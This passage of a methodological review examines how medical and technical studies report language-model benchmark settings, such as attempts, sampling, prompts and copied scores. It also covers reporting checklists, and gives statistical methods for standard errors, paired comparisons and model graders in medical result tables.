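None of the guidelines requires authors to print the number of solved examples beside every score in a comparison. REFINE comes closest, since authors who follow it report how zero-shot and few-shot prompts changed the results, but that item covers only the models they tested themselves. Türkoğlu's Rule 3 would prevent mixed settings among rerun models, but a score marked as copied could still come from a prompt with a different number of examples.

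The invented table in the opening section illustrates the effect of this omission. Suppose the researchers had tested only model C and copied the scores of A and B. They could describe C's settings, prompt and number of attempts in full, as MI-CLEAR-LLM requires, and print the same three numbers. Readers would still not learn that A's score came from a vote, that B's was the highest of five, or that both models were given solved examples.

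The checklist items also don't mention reasoning effort. "Similar settings" could include it, and a careful author would report it, but most of the checklists' examples are sampling settings. For current reasoning models, omitting reasoning effort can matter more than omitting temperature.

### How much do medical studies report?

Three groups have counted how many medical studies include these details:

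| Audit | Studies | Published | Attempts | Sampling settings | Full prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | 159 in leading medical journals | November 2022 to June 2024 | 25 gave the number (16%) | No separate count | 78 (49%) |
| Suh and colleagues | 246 in radiology | November 2022 to December 2024 | 56 gave the number (23%) | 41 gave at least one (17%) | 101 (41%) |
| Konzmann and colleagues | 31 on tumour boards | 2023 to November 2025 | 9 tested repeated queries (29%) | 3 in full, 28 in part | 23 (74%) |

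Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, searched journals ranked in the top 10% by impact factor in each of 59 specialties. Of the 159 studies they examined, only 24 clearly documented how they handled randomness. The paper's title refers to adherence to the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist, but the search ended in June 2024, before the checklist existed. The counts are therefore a baseline for later audits and can't show that anyone ignored the checklist.

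*Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined radiology studies from a wider range of journals. Of the 56 that gave the number of attempts, 51 had queried the model more than once, and 42 of those explained how they combined the answers. The abstract and main table put the number of studies that reported sampling settings at 41, but two passages in the text put it at 34 (13.8%). The figure of 41 is more plausible because it matches the sum of the 17 earlier and 24 later studies in the same table.

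A tumour board is a meeting of specialists who decide on a cancer patient's treatment. In *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies that had mostly compared a model's recommendations with such a board's decisions. In one study of 362 breast cancer patients, only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent when the researchers repeated the same query. In another, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. Without repeated queries, a reader can't tell how consistent a model's responses are. Konzmann and colleagues rated the studies with their own scheme, which nobody has validated.

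Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, reviewed 137 studies to help prepare another checklist, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART). They searched for studies in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. One study fully described the version of the model, and 36 described none of its characteristics. No study gave a comprehensive description, which would have included the temperature, token length, penalties, language and several other details. Some studies may therefore have reported the temperature but left out other details.

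The two audits' figures for version reporting aren't directly comparable. Ko and colleagues found that 97% of studies reported the model's version, and Suh and colleagues found that 28% did. The second audit counted only exact versions, which excludes names such as "GPT-4o". A researcher who helped write MI-CLEAR-LLM worked on both audits. This may have influenced which omissions the auditors looked for, but it is no reason to doubt the counts.

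Some researchers could not have reported a temperature. Of the 84 studies in the audit by Ko and colleagues that said how they accessed a model, 55 used a public chat website, where users usually can't see or set the temperature. But any researcher can count attempts, and 190 of the 246 radiology studies didn't report the number.

Most of these studies tested chatbots on clinical cases or questions rather than compiling tables of benchmark scores. Only 116 of the 246 radiology studies tested more than one model. The audits show that medical authors and reviewers often overlook generation settings and repeated attempts, but none of the auditors counted how often medical tables contain copied scores or mix zero-shot with few-shot results.

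### Did reporting improve after the checklists appeared?

Suh and colleagues compared studies published before 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online, with studies published from then until the end of the year. Their counts imply the confidence intervals in the last column:

| What the study reported | Before (124 studies) | After (122 studies) | Change in points, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
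| Full prompts | 64 (51.6%) | 37 (30.3%) | −33 to −9 |
| Number of attempts | 34 (27.4%) | 22 (18.0%) | −20 to +1 |
| Any sampling setting | 17 (13.7%) | 24 (19.7%) | −3 to +15 |
| Exact model version | 33 (26.6%) | 35 (28.7%) | −9 to +13 |

Only the fall in the share of studies reporting full prompts was statistically significant after a correction for the 27 comparisons in the table. The counts don't establish what caused this fall, so it shouldn't be attributed to the checklist. Part of it came from a shift towards partial prompts, which rose from 26% to 40% of studies. The mix of studies may also have changed, for example to include more projects that used many prompts and printed only a few.

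The comparison provides very little evidence about whether TRIPOD-LLM works, because few authors in the second group could have used it. The July 2024 version was a preprint, and the journal version came out on 8 January 2025, after the period ended. MI-CLEAR-LLM appeared in September 2024, so some of the "after" studies were published before it.

Papers also take months to go through review. Ko and colleagues submitted their audit in November 2024, and it went online in March 2025. With the same four-month delay, a paper published on the last day of 2024 would have been submitted around the end of August, when TRIPOD-LLM was a month-old preprint and MI-CLEAR-LLM didn't exist yet. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that publication dates may hide the true effect of the guidelines for this reason.

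The study was also too small to rule out a useful improvement. The interval for sampling settings includes a rise of 15 percentage points, which would have more than doubled the share of studies that reported any of these settings. A researcher would need about 310 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 23% to 33% in the share that give the number of attempts. Suh and colleagues had about 120.

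The comparison does show that reporting was not clearly improving on its own during 2024, even as more researchers gained experience with language models. The tumour-board review includes studies up to November 2025, and only three of its 31 studies gave complete settings. This suggests that the gaps lasted longer, but the review doesn't separate early studies from late ones. A better test would use papers submitted in 2026 and compare journals that require a checklist with similar journals that don't.

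### Do technical papers do better?

Audits of computer science papers have found gaps in reporting settings similar to those in medical studies. Pattnayak and Bhatia examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on systems with several steps, and 75% had no randomness controls. They tried to reconstruct the evaluations in 20 of the papers using only the text and appendix, and report succeeding for two.

The count of two successful reconstructions may be too high. The researchers counted a reconstruction as successful only if the paper fully specified every essential component. But their breakdown of the same 20 papers shows that no paper fully specified the model, the decoding parameters or the generation prompt, so by their rule the count should have been zero. Either count supports the conclusion that papers rarely contain enough detail.

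In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two scores on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. After an afternoon with both reports, they still couldn't tell which score to cite. The scores came from different scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

They then scored 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of up to five kinds of information. The eight papers on agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps) averaged 0.38, and the four on older question or coding benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, averaged 0.66. The gap came mainly from the scores for the benchmark's version, the cost of the test and the types of failure. For generation settings, the agent papers scored slightly higher, averaging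 0.56 against 0.50. One auditor scored all the papers, and another could reasonably have given different half-points.

Neither audit covers copied scores, but Türkoğlu does. He drew a random sample of 40 reports on models whose weights anyone can download, and checked where the comparison scores came from:

| Origin of the comparison scores | Reports |
|---|---|
| The developer reran every comparison model under one setup | 8 |
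| The developer copied some of the scores | 18 |
| The developer copied all of the scores | 4 |
| The report does not make the origin clear | 10 |

The 18 reports in the second row may be the hardest to read, because they mix scores from the developer's own tests with scores copied from elsewhere. Türkoğlu did not count how many of them marked the copied scores. Some reports avoid this problem. Mistral 7B's developers reran every model in their comparison, and OLMoE's developers also ran all evaluations themselves, with five examples in each prompt.

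Two language models coded the 40 reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that every quotation they relied on was in the text. No human has checked the coding. The first two models agreed about rerunning in 85% of the reports and about copying in 82%, so the counts could be wrong by a few reports. That would not change the finding that most developers do not rerun every model. The sample doesn't include medical journals, but many of the scores in medical tables come from developers' reports.

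### Are checklists worth the trouble?

Some people complain that checklists burden authors. A medical researcher in 2026 can choose among several overlapping guidelines, and TRIPOD-LLM alone has 50 subitems. Gallifant and colleagues reduced the work of completing it by leaving out items that don't apply to a given kind of study and by providing a website that produces the completed form.

The details readers most need when comparing benchmark scores can fit in one sentence, such as "We sent each question once, at temperature 0, with a limit of 2,048 tokens and no solved examples." A full record of every prompt takes longer, and Park and colleagues ask for it only if feasible. The complaint about burden is reasonable for the long guidelines, but not for these few details.

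*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* points out that a company may not disclose the exact version of a closed model. It recommends that authors give the company's own version label and the dates of use, keep transcripts of the inputs and outputs, and say so if the company doesn't promise to keep the model unchanged.

Another complaint is that authors complete checklists without reporting anything useful. The TRIPOD-LLM form makes this easy. A completed copy in *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement* contains page numbers and "N/A" but no settings. Item 6c also combines the prompt, seed, temperature, output limit and penalties, so an author who reported only the temperature could truthfully enter a page number for the whole item.

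REFINE improves on this with a "partial" option. A form with separate blanks for the temperature, number of attempts and number of examples would be harder to fill in without giving the information, and an editor could see at once what was missing.

None of the audits compares completed forms with the papers they describe, so it is unknown how often authors tick boxes without changing what they report. Some authors seem to use the checklists. *LLM Accuracy in Neuroradiology Cases (2026)* states that its method followed MI-CLEAR-LLM, but it appeared in the journal that published that checklist, so it is weak evidence of wider use.

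A voluntary checklist also puts honest authors at a disadvantage. Türkoğlu makes this point about claims that a new design helps. Admitting that nobody tested such a claim takes no computation, but it makes the claim look weaker. Similarly, a team that writes "best of five runs" looks less impressive than a team that did the same and didn't say so. If a journal requires everyone to state the number of runs, teams can no longer gain an advantage by leaving it out.

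### Journal rules or automatic records?

According to Gallifant and colleagues, many journals recommend TRIPOD guidelines, often in their instructions to authors. But a journal can recommend a checklist and still accept a paper that omits the number of attempts. Most of the studies in the medical audits passed review without giving that number, although a reviewer needs only a few minutes to look for it. Publication in a leading journal made no obvious difference. In the leading journals, 16% of studies gave the number, compared with 23% in the wider radiology sample, although the two audits covered different fields.

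Technical conferences have used checklists for longer. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, ran a reproducibility programme with a checklist in 2019. Pattnayak and Bhatia found no seed and no policy on repeated runs in *RankRAG*, a paper from the 2024 meeting, though one paper isn't enough to show that the checklist failed. Pattnayak and Bhatia also note that such checklists were mainly about training, data and code, so an author could complete one properly without describing how the evaluation was run.

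Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the 12 papers they examined. They doubt that stricter peer review would fix this, and argue that software should record the settings automatically during the test. Their argument is partly convincing. A reviewer can notice that a temperature is missing, but months after the test the authors may no longer know what it was.

They propose a small machine-readable file for each result, containing the benchmark's version, the model's name, the temperature, the output limit, the seed, the number of passes per task, the date and the cost. They wrote additions of about 30 lines for two open agent programs that save this file at the end of each run. A leaderboard could require the file with every submission and show which fields the developer had filled in, without running any models.

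Automatic records can also be incomplete or wrong. The checking program rejects missing fields and wrong data types but would accept a temperature of 999. The example file has no field for the number of solved examples, and it stores the system prompt only as a hash, a code that lets readers check whether two prompts are identical but not read them. The file may also record a setting that never took effect, like the reasoning effort that was lost between OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock.

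A developer can run a test ten times and submit only the file from the best run. Every entry in that file would be true, including "one pass per task". Readers could detect the selection only if the software logged every run where the developer couldn't delete it, or if the developer announced the number of runs in advance. Research done through a chat website produces no such file.

Journal rules and automatic records therefore address different reporting problems. Software is better at recording settings, and could easily record the number of examples too. Only authors can say how many results they discarded and which scores they copied, so journals have to ask them and reject tables that omit this information. Either measure would help more if model developers also adopted it. Developers usually publish their release reports without peer review, and a medical journal that makes authors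 mark copied scores still can't supply settings the developer never published.

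## What should a comparable table of medical results contain?

A comparable table gives each score with the facts readers need to judge whether a gap in scores comes from the models or the evaluation procedure. The minimum record below is a proposal, not an existing standard. It combines items from the medical checklists, Türkoğlu's rule on copied scores, and evidence about which choices change scores.

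| Field | What to print in the table | What to put in a supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version | Hosting company and access dates |
| Dataset | Name, split, number of questions | Dataset version, number of options, list of questions used or removed |
| Solved examples | Number | Text of the examples and how the authors chose them |
| Prompt | Shared or tuned for each model | Full wording and number of wordings tried |
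| Generation strategy | Answers per question, combining rule, reasoning effort | Temperature, top-p, output limit, seed |
| Runs | Number | Score of each run |
| Result | Mean and standard error | Spread between runs, result on each question |
| Failed or unreadable answers | Share, if above 1% | Scoring rule and extraction script |
| Origin | Own test, or the source of a copied score | Where the score appears in that source |

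If a value is the same in every row, it can appear once above the table, which keeps most tables narrow enough to print.

The table should name the company that hosted the model, because the same model can score differently on two services. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) asked one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo the same 100 questions about compass directions, 90 times through Microsoft and 90 times through OpenAI. The mean scores were 83.3% and 84.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

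The same dataset name can also refer to different sets of questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, compared fourteen models on four medical benchmarks. They used 1,000 of the 4,183 MedMCQA validation questions and 303 questions from Medbullets, although they describe Medbullets as having 308. For *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, reviewers removed 3,222 of 49,147 entries from the source datasets because of poor quality, so its "MedQA" may not contain exactly the same questions as the MedQA used in other papers.

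Reasoning effort should be in the table itself, because a reader who misses it can draw the wrong conclusion. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, o4-mini averaged 77.22% and GPT-5 averaged 75.98%, but the team had set GPT-5's reasoning effort to "minimal". Nananukul and Kejriwal ran Qwen 3.5 9B with reasoning on and Qwen 3.5 35B with reasoning off, but they report this in a note in the supplement rather than in the main table. Both models score 91.91% on MedQA in that table, so a reader who sees only the table could conclude that the larger model is no better.

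The table should also state what each human score represents. AutoMedPrompt, by Wu and colleagues, lists "human performance" on MedQA as 60.0%, which is the passing score. Nananukul and Kejriwal list both the 60.0% passing score and an expert score of 87.0%. Both papers give 78.0% for PubMedQA, but one labels it an expert score and the other attributes it to a single test taker.

### Unknown, best and mixed entries

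Authors should write "not reported" where they don't know a value, because a blank can also mean zero, "not applicable" or "same as above". They should write "provider's default, value unknown" for a setting they left at the default in their own test, and "not tested" where there was no test. The AutoMedPrompt table has "N/A" for Med-PaLM 2 on NephSAP, the kidney benchmark, where "not tested" would be clearer.

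A maximum should appear only beside the mean and the number of tries, for example "85.2 (mean of 5 runs; highest 86.5)". A copied maximum whose mean can't be found can be labeled "highest of several, number not reported", but it shouldn't be ranked or set in bold. A score from a prompt that the developer chose using separate questions should be labeled "tuned", with the size of the search, rather than treated as a maximum.

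Zero-shot and few-shot scores should be in separate columns if most models have both, and in separate blocks of rows if they don't. Scores from single answers and scores from votes over several answers should be separated in the same way. Authors should rank models and bold the best scores only within a column or block, since many readers look only at the bold numbers.

Nananukul and Kejriwal follow part of this advice. Their table gives a 95% confidence interval for every score they measured and lists copied results from 2022 and 2023 in a separate block without intervals. This makes it harder to mistake an old score for a new measurement.

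The separate block doesn't supply the missing procedures, though. It labels Codex's 60.2% on MedQA "5-shot CoT" and omits that the score came from a vote among 100 answers. It also gives Med-PaLM 2 a PubMedQA score of 77.4%, which matches none of the four scores in the model's paper. Columns for each score's strategy and source would have exposed both problems.

### Why more runs can't replace more questions

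Miller gives a formula that separates the two sources of error described earlier, the choice of questions and the variation between runs. With $n$ questions and $K$ answers to each, the standard error of the mean score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_q + V_g/K}{n}}$$

Here $V_q$ is the variance across questions of the model's chance of answering correctly, and $V_g$ is the average variance from generating the answers. More runs shrink only the second term, while more questions shrink both.

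Suppose a model always answers 80% of MedQA's questions correctly, always gets 10% wrong, and gets the remaining 10% right half the time. Its expected accuracy is 85%, $V_q$ is 0.1025 and $V_g$ is 0.025. With 1,273 questions, the standard error is 1.00 percentage points for one run, 0.92 for five runs and 0.90 for an unlimited number.

Single-run scores would have a standard deviation of only 0.44 points, and the mean of five runs would have one of about 0.2. Reporting "85.0 ± 0.2" would correctly describe how much that mean varies when the test is repeated on the same questions. But a reader who took the ± 0.2 as the uncertainty in the model's accuracy on similar questions would think the score more than four times as precise as it is.

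The error bars in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* are of this narrower kind. The team ran 56 models five times on each of six datasets in 12 languages, and the error bars show the standard deviation across the five runs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the standard deviations in the first detailed results table are around 0.02 points. This means the model gave almost the same answers every time, but it doesn't measure how the model would do on other questions. The repeated runs are still useful because they rule out a lucky run as the reason for a high score.

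A table should label the kind of error it reports. The standard error over questions should go beside the score, and the spread between runs can go in another column or the supplement.

Blackwell and colleagues recommend a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed unless the aim is to test creativity or default settings, but Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ordinary sampling, the variance between questions, $V_q$, is 1/12, and the variance from generating answers, $V_g$, is 1/6. Greedy decoding makes every question a certain success or a certain failure, so $V_g$ falls to 0 but $V_q$ rises to 1/4. The total variance is still 1/4, but repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

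*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, most of the noise came from generating the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A temperature of 0 is sensible when others need to reproduce a score, but it doesn't make the score a better estimate. For a medical table, the best temperature is usually the one the model will run at when clinicians use it.

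### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models tend to find the same questions hard, so their scores rise and fall together when the questions change. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference on each question. Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,273 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 1,000 | 90 |
| A wrong | 60 | 123 |

A scores 85.6% and B scores 83.3%. The 1,123 questions on which they agree don't affect the gap. If $b$ questions are right only for A and $c$ only for B, the gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

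$$SE_{A-B} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 90$ and $c = 60$, the gap is 2.4 points and the standard error is 0.96 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 4.2 points, so A is probably better. If the reader ignores the pairing and combines the two separate standard errors, the standard error of the gap rises to 1.4 points. The interval then runs from −0.5 to 5.2 points and no longer shows a clear difference.

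Miller suggests a second table for such comparisons, showing the gap between the two models, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the models' results. The correlation here is 0.55. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models.

Checking whether two printed intervals overlap is a poor substitute for a paired test. Nananukul and Kejriwal report MedQA scores of 92.0% for MedGemma 27B (interval 90.4% to 93.4%) and 89.9% for Llama 4 Maverick (88.1% to 91.4%). These intervals overlap, but the difference may still be significant. MedGemma made 102 errors and Llama made 129. If at least 21 of those errors were on the same questions, the paired difference is significant at the 5% level. All twelve models in the main comparison missed the same 12 questions, so 21 shared errors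 for these two would not be surprising. The team has published its outputs, so anyone can count the shared errors.

Readers of a table with copied scores can't pair the models' results question by question. Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models near 85% on MedQA, that is 1.0 point, compared with 1.4 if the scores are treated as independent. The rule applies only if both models answered the same questions, and it doesn't account for the differences in prompts or settings that usually come with a copied score.

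Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison than for a single score. Most of the variance in one model's score usually comes from some questions being harder than others. Subtracting the other model's result on each question removes much of that variance but leaves the noise from generating the answers, which Wang found was typically the larger part of what remained. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant with one answer per task and no pairing. Either pairing or averaging many answers per task lowers that to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

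Translations of the same question are not independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when he treated the 2,500 items as independent and 1.62 when he grouped the translations of each problem. If a multilingual average is meant to generalise to other languages, the choice of languages adds uncertainty too. In *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), most standard errors were between 0.1 and 0.5 points with a fixed set of languages, and all were at least 0.5 when the choice of languages was also treated as random.

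The usual interval also fails on very small tests. For 74 correct answers out of 75, it runs from 96.1% to 101.3%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 92.8% to 99.8%. A position paper cited in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against the usual method below a few hundred questions, while Wang considers just over 100 enough. A medical table that includes small subsets can use Wilson intervals throughout to avoid choosing between these cutoffs.

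### The AutoMedPrompt table rebuilt

The table below applies these rules to the scores that Wu and colleagues printed in one block. The settings for the copied scores come from the matching sources identified earlier. Standard errors, in parentheses, assume 500 questions for PubMedQA, 1,273 for MedQA and 500 for NephSAP. "Elsewhere" means the score is in another block because the procedure was different.

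| Block | Model and procedure | PubMedQA | MedQA | NephSAP | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | Llama 3 70B | 71.6 (2.0) | 75.2 (1.2) | 61.6 (2.2) | Own test |
| No examples | Llama 3 70B, reasoning template | 71.4 (2.0) | 76.4 (1.2) | 48.0 (2.2) | Own test |
| No examples | Llama 3 70B, AutoMedPrompt | 82.6 (1.7) | 77.7 (1.2) | 63.8 (2.1) | Own test |
| No examples | GPT-4 | Elsewhere | 81.7 (1.1) | Elsewhere | Matches Microsoft |
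| No examples, fine-tuned on each benchmark | MEDITRON-70B | 80.0 (1.8) | 65.4 (1.3) | Elsewhere | Matches its developers' paper |
| Few-shot | Llama 3 70B, number of examples not reported | 76.0 (1.9) | 75.4 (1.2) | 58.8 (2.2) | Own test |
| Few-shot | GPT-4-base, listed as five-shot | 80.4 (1.8) | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | Matches the Med-PaLM 2 paper |
| Several answers combined | GPT-4, Medprompt | 82.0 (1.7) | 90.2 (0.8) | Not tested | Matches the Medprompt paper |
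| Several answers combined | Yi 34B, OpenMedLM | 77.3 (unclear) | 72.6 (1.3) | Not tested | Matches the OpenMedLM paper |
| Several answers combined | Med-PaLM 2, two different procedures | 81.8 (1.7) | 85.4 (1.0) | Not tested | Matches its developers' paper |
| Procedure not reported | Claude 3 Opus | 74.9 (unclear) | 64.7 (1.3) | 40.8 (2.2) | Not reported |
| Procedure not reported | GPT-4 | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | 63.6 (2.2) | Not reported |
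| Procedure not reported | MEDITRON-70B | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | 29.8 (2.0) | Apparently own test |

The table would list the number of runs, the temperature and the share of unreadable answers as "not reported" for all the team's own tests. Scores from a single run on 500 questions move in steps of 0.2 points, so 74.9% and 77.3% must come from an average or a different number of questions. The standard errors for those two scores are therefore unclear.

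The clearest remaining result is AutoMedPrompt's gain on PubMedQA. With AutoMedPrompt, the model answered 55 more questions correctly than with the zero-shot prompt, and 33 more than with random examples. Both differences are significant even in the worst case, where the model answered every question correctly with at least one of the two prompts being compared.

On MedQA, the model answered 284 questions wrong with AutoMedPrompt and 316 with the zero-shot prompt. AutoMedPrompt's lead of 32 questions is significant if the model got at least 167 questions wrong with both prompts. That is plausible, since the same model was used with each prompt, but checking it requires the result on each question. On NephSAP the lead is 11 questions. It would be significant only if the model was right with one prompt and wrong with the other on 31 questions or fewer, which is unlikely.

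The record on PubMedQA cannot be used to rank models, because AutoMedPrompt is in a different block of the table from Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2. The claim to have surpassed GPT-4 on NephSAP is not supported either, because GPT-4's procedure is unknown. Both leads were also within sampling error.

Two rankings of models on MedQA are more reliable. GPT-4 leads Yi 34B by 17.6 points under similar procedures, far more than chance or small differences in the prompt could explain. It also leads Llama 3 by 6.5 points when neither is given examples. The prompts differed in that comparison, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but GPT-4 probably does perform better.

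The drop in the NephSAP score from 61.6% to 48.0% with the reasoning template is too large to be chance, but it may not reflect a loss of medical knowledge. If the model used answer tags, the extraction script took the letter inside them. Otherwise it took the first standalone capital letter from A to E, so it would count the first word of "A patient with osteoporosis" as answer A. In one printed example, the model named both B and D as correct. Wu and colleagues also checked answers by hand, but they don't report how many were unreadable, so readers can't tell how much of the drop came from the format.

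### What do repeated runs cost?

Repeated runs on multiple-choice questions are often cheap. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $60.60 to run twelve models once on 3,076 questions. Each model cost between $0.16 (Llama 3.1 8B) and $20.03 (MedGemma 27B). Five runs of all twelve would have cost about $303 at the same prices. The cost grows quickly in larger designs. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* required about 32.5 million responses, 26 million of them for the four extra runs.

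Blackwell and colleagues suggest adding runs until the result is stable enough. They use a prediction interval, the range in which the mean of another equally large set of runs should fall. For $k$ runs with a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval extends

$$t_{k-1}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

on either side of the mean, where $t_{k-1}$ is a factor that allows for the small number of runs. If three runs score 84.6%, 85.0% and 85.4%, $s$ is 0.4, $t_2$ is 4.30, and the interval is 85.0% plus or minus 1.4 points. It is wide because three runs give a poor estimate of $s$.

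At a temperature of 0 with a fixed seed, the team rarely needed more than three runs to get an interval less than 1 point wide. The experiment tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on questions with one-word answers, so reasoning models may need more runs.

A small group can learn about as much from fewer answers by using the results on each question, not just the total scores. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions and estimated the noise between runs in two ways. The estimate based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate based on the results for individual questions.

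A reasonable minimum is one run on the full test and a second run on 300 randomly chosen questions. If a share $d$ of those 300 answers changes between right and wrong from one run to the other, the standard deviation of the score between full runs is about $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$, where $n$ is the number of questions in the full test. With 15 changes, $d$ is 0.05, and the standard deviation on MedQA's 1,273 questions is 0.44 points. This takes 1,573 answers per model instead of 6,365 for five full runs. It works only if the model generates new answers in the second run, so the two runs shouldn't use the same fixed seed.

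The version with fewer full runs is enough for a gap of 5 points on MedQA. For a gap of 1 or 2 points, the group needs more full runs and a paired comparison, and even these may not show whether the difference is real. With a paired standard error of 1 point, a significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 points, and a lower chance for smaller differences. Miller calculates that on a benchmark of 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one would lower the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, under his assumptions about how difficulty varies.

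Saving and publishing the result on each question takes almost no extra work, and it lets other researchers do the paired comparison later. If a group can make only one improvement, this is probably the best one.

### When a model grades the answers

Open-ended answers need a grader, and the choice of grader is part of the procedure. If the grader is a model, the record should also contain its version, its instructions, whether it is one of the models under test, how often its grades matched those of qualified people, and how many answers it failed to grade.

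Open-ended and multiple-choice scores also need separate columns. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from three benchmarks, the average score of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the models' ranking changed. MedGemma 27B led Mistral Large 3 by about 1 point with the options and trailed it by almost 9 without them. Part of the drop comes from questions that have no single correct answer without the options, such as a MedMCQA question that asks for "the true statement" about a kind of tooth.

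The paper's grader was Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the models tested. It used the same instructions for every model. A reviewer agreed with 49 of 50 of the grader's verdicts on open-ended answers. The paper discloses that the reviewer was a veterinarian, which is worth recording because a physician might have judged some answers differently.

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't correct for a grader that is too strict or too lenient. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, because they ignored variation from the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions.

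If the choice of questions contributes a standard error of 1 point and the choice of grader a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined error is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.2$ points. Using four times as many questions would lower it only to 2.1, while averaging three independently chosen graders would lower it to 1.5. If the same grader scores two models, its general strictness mostly cancels out of the gap between their scores, but any preference for one model's style remains.

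Grading can also cost more than answering. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid $18.85 for open-ended answers from twelve models and about $105 for grading, although the $105 also covers another experiment. A small group could grade all the answers with one model and a random sample of 200 with a second, then report how much the two models' scores differ on that sample.

The grader must also be the same for every score in a column. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* includes a small test with 30 open-ended questions in six languages. A model graded the English answers, while two medical experts graded each answer in the other five languages. A gap between the English and Swahili scores in that test could come from the language, the graders or both.
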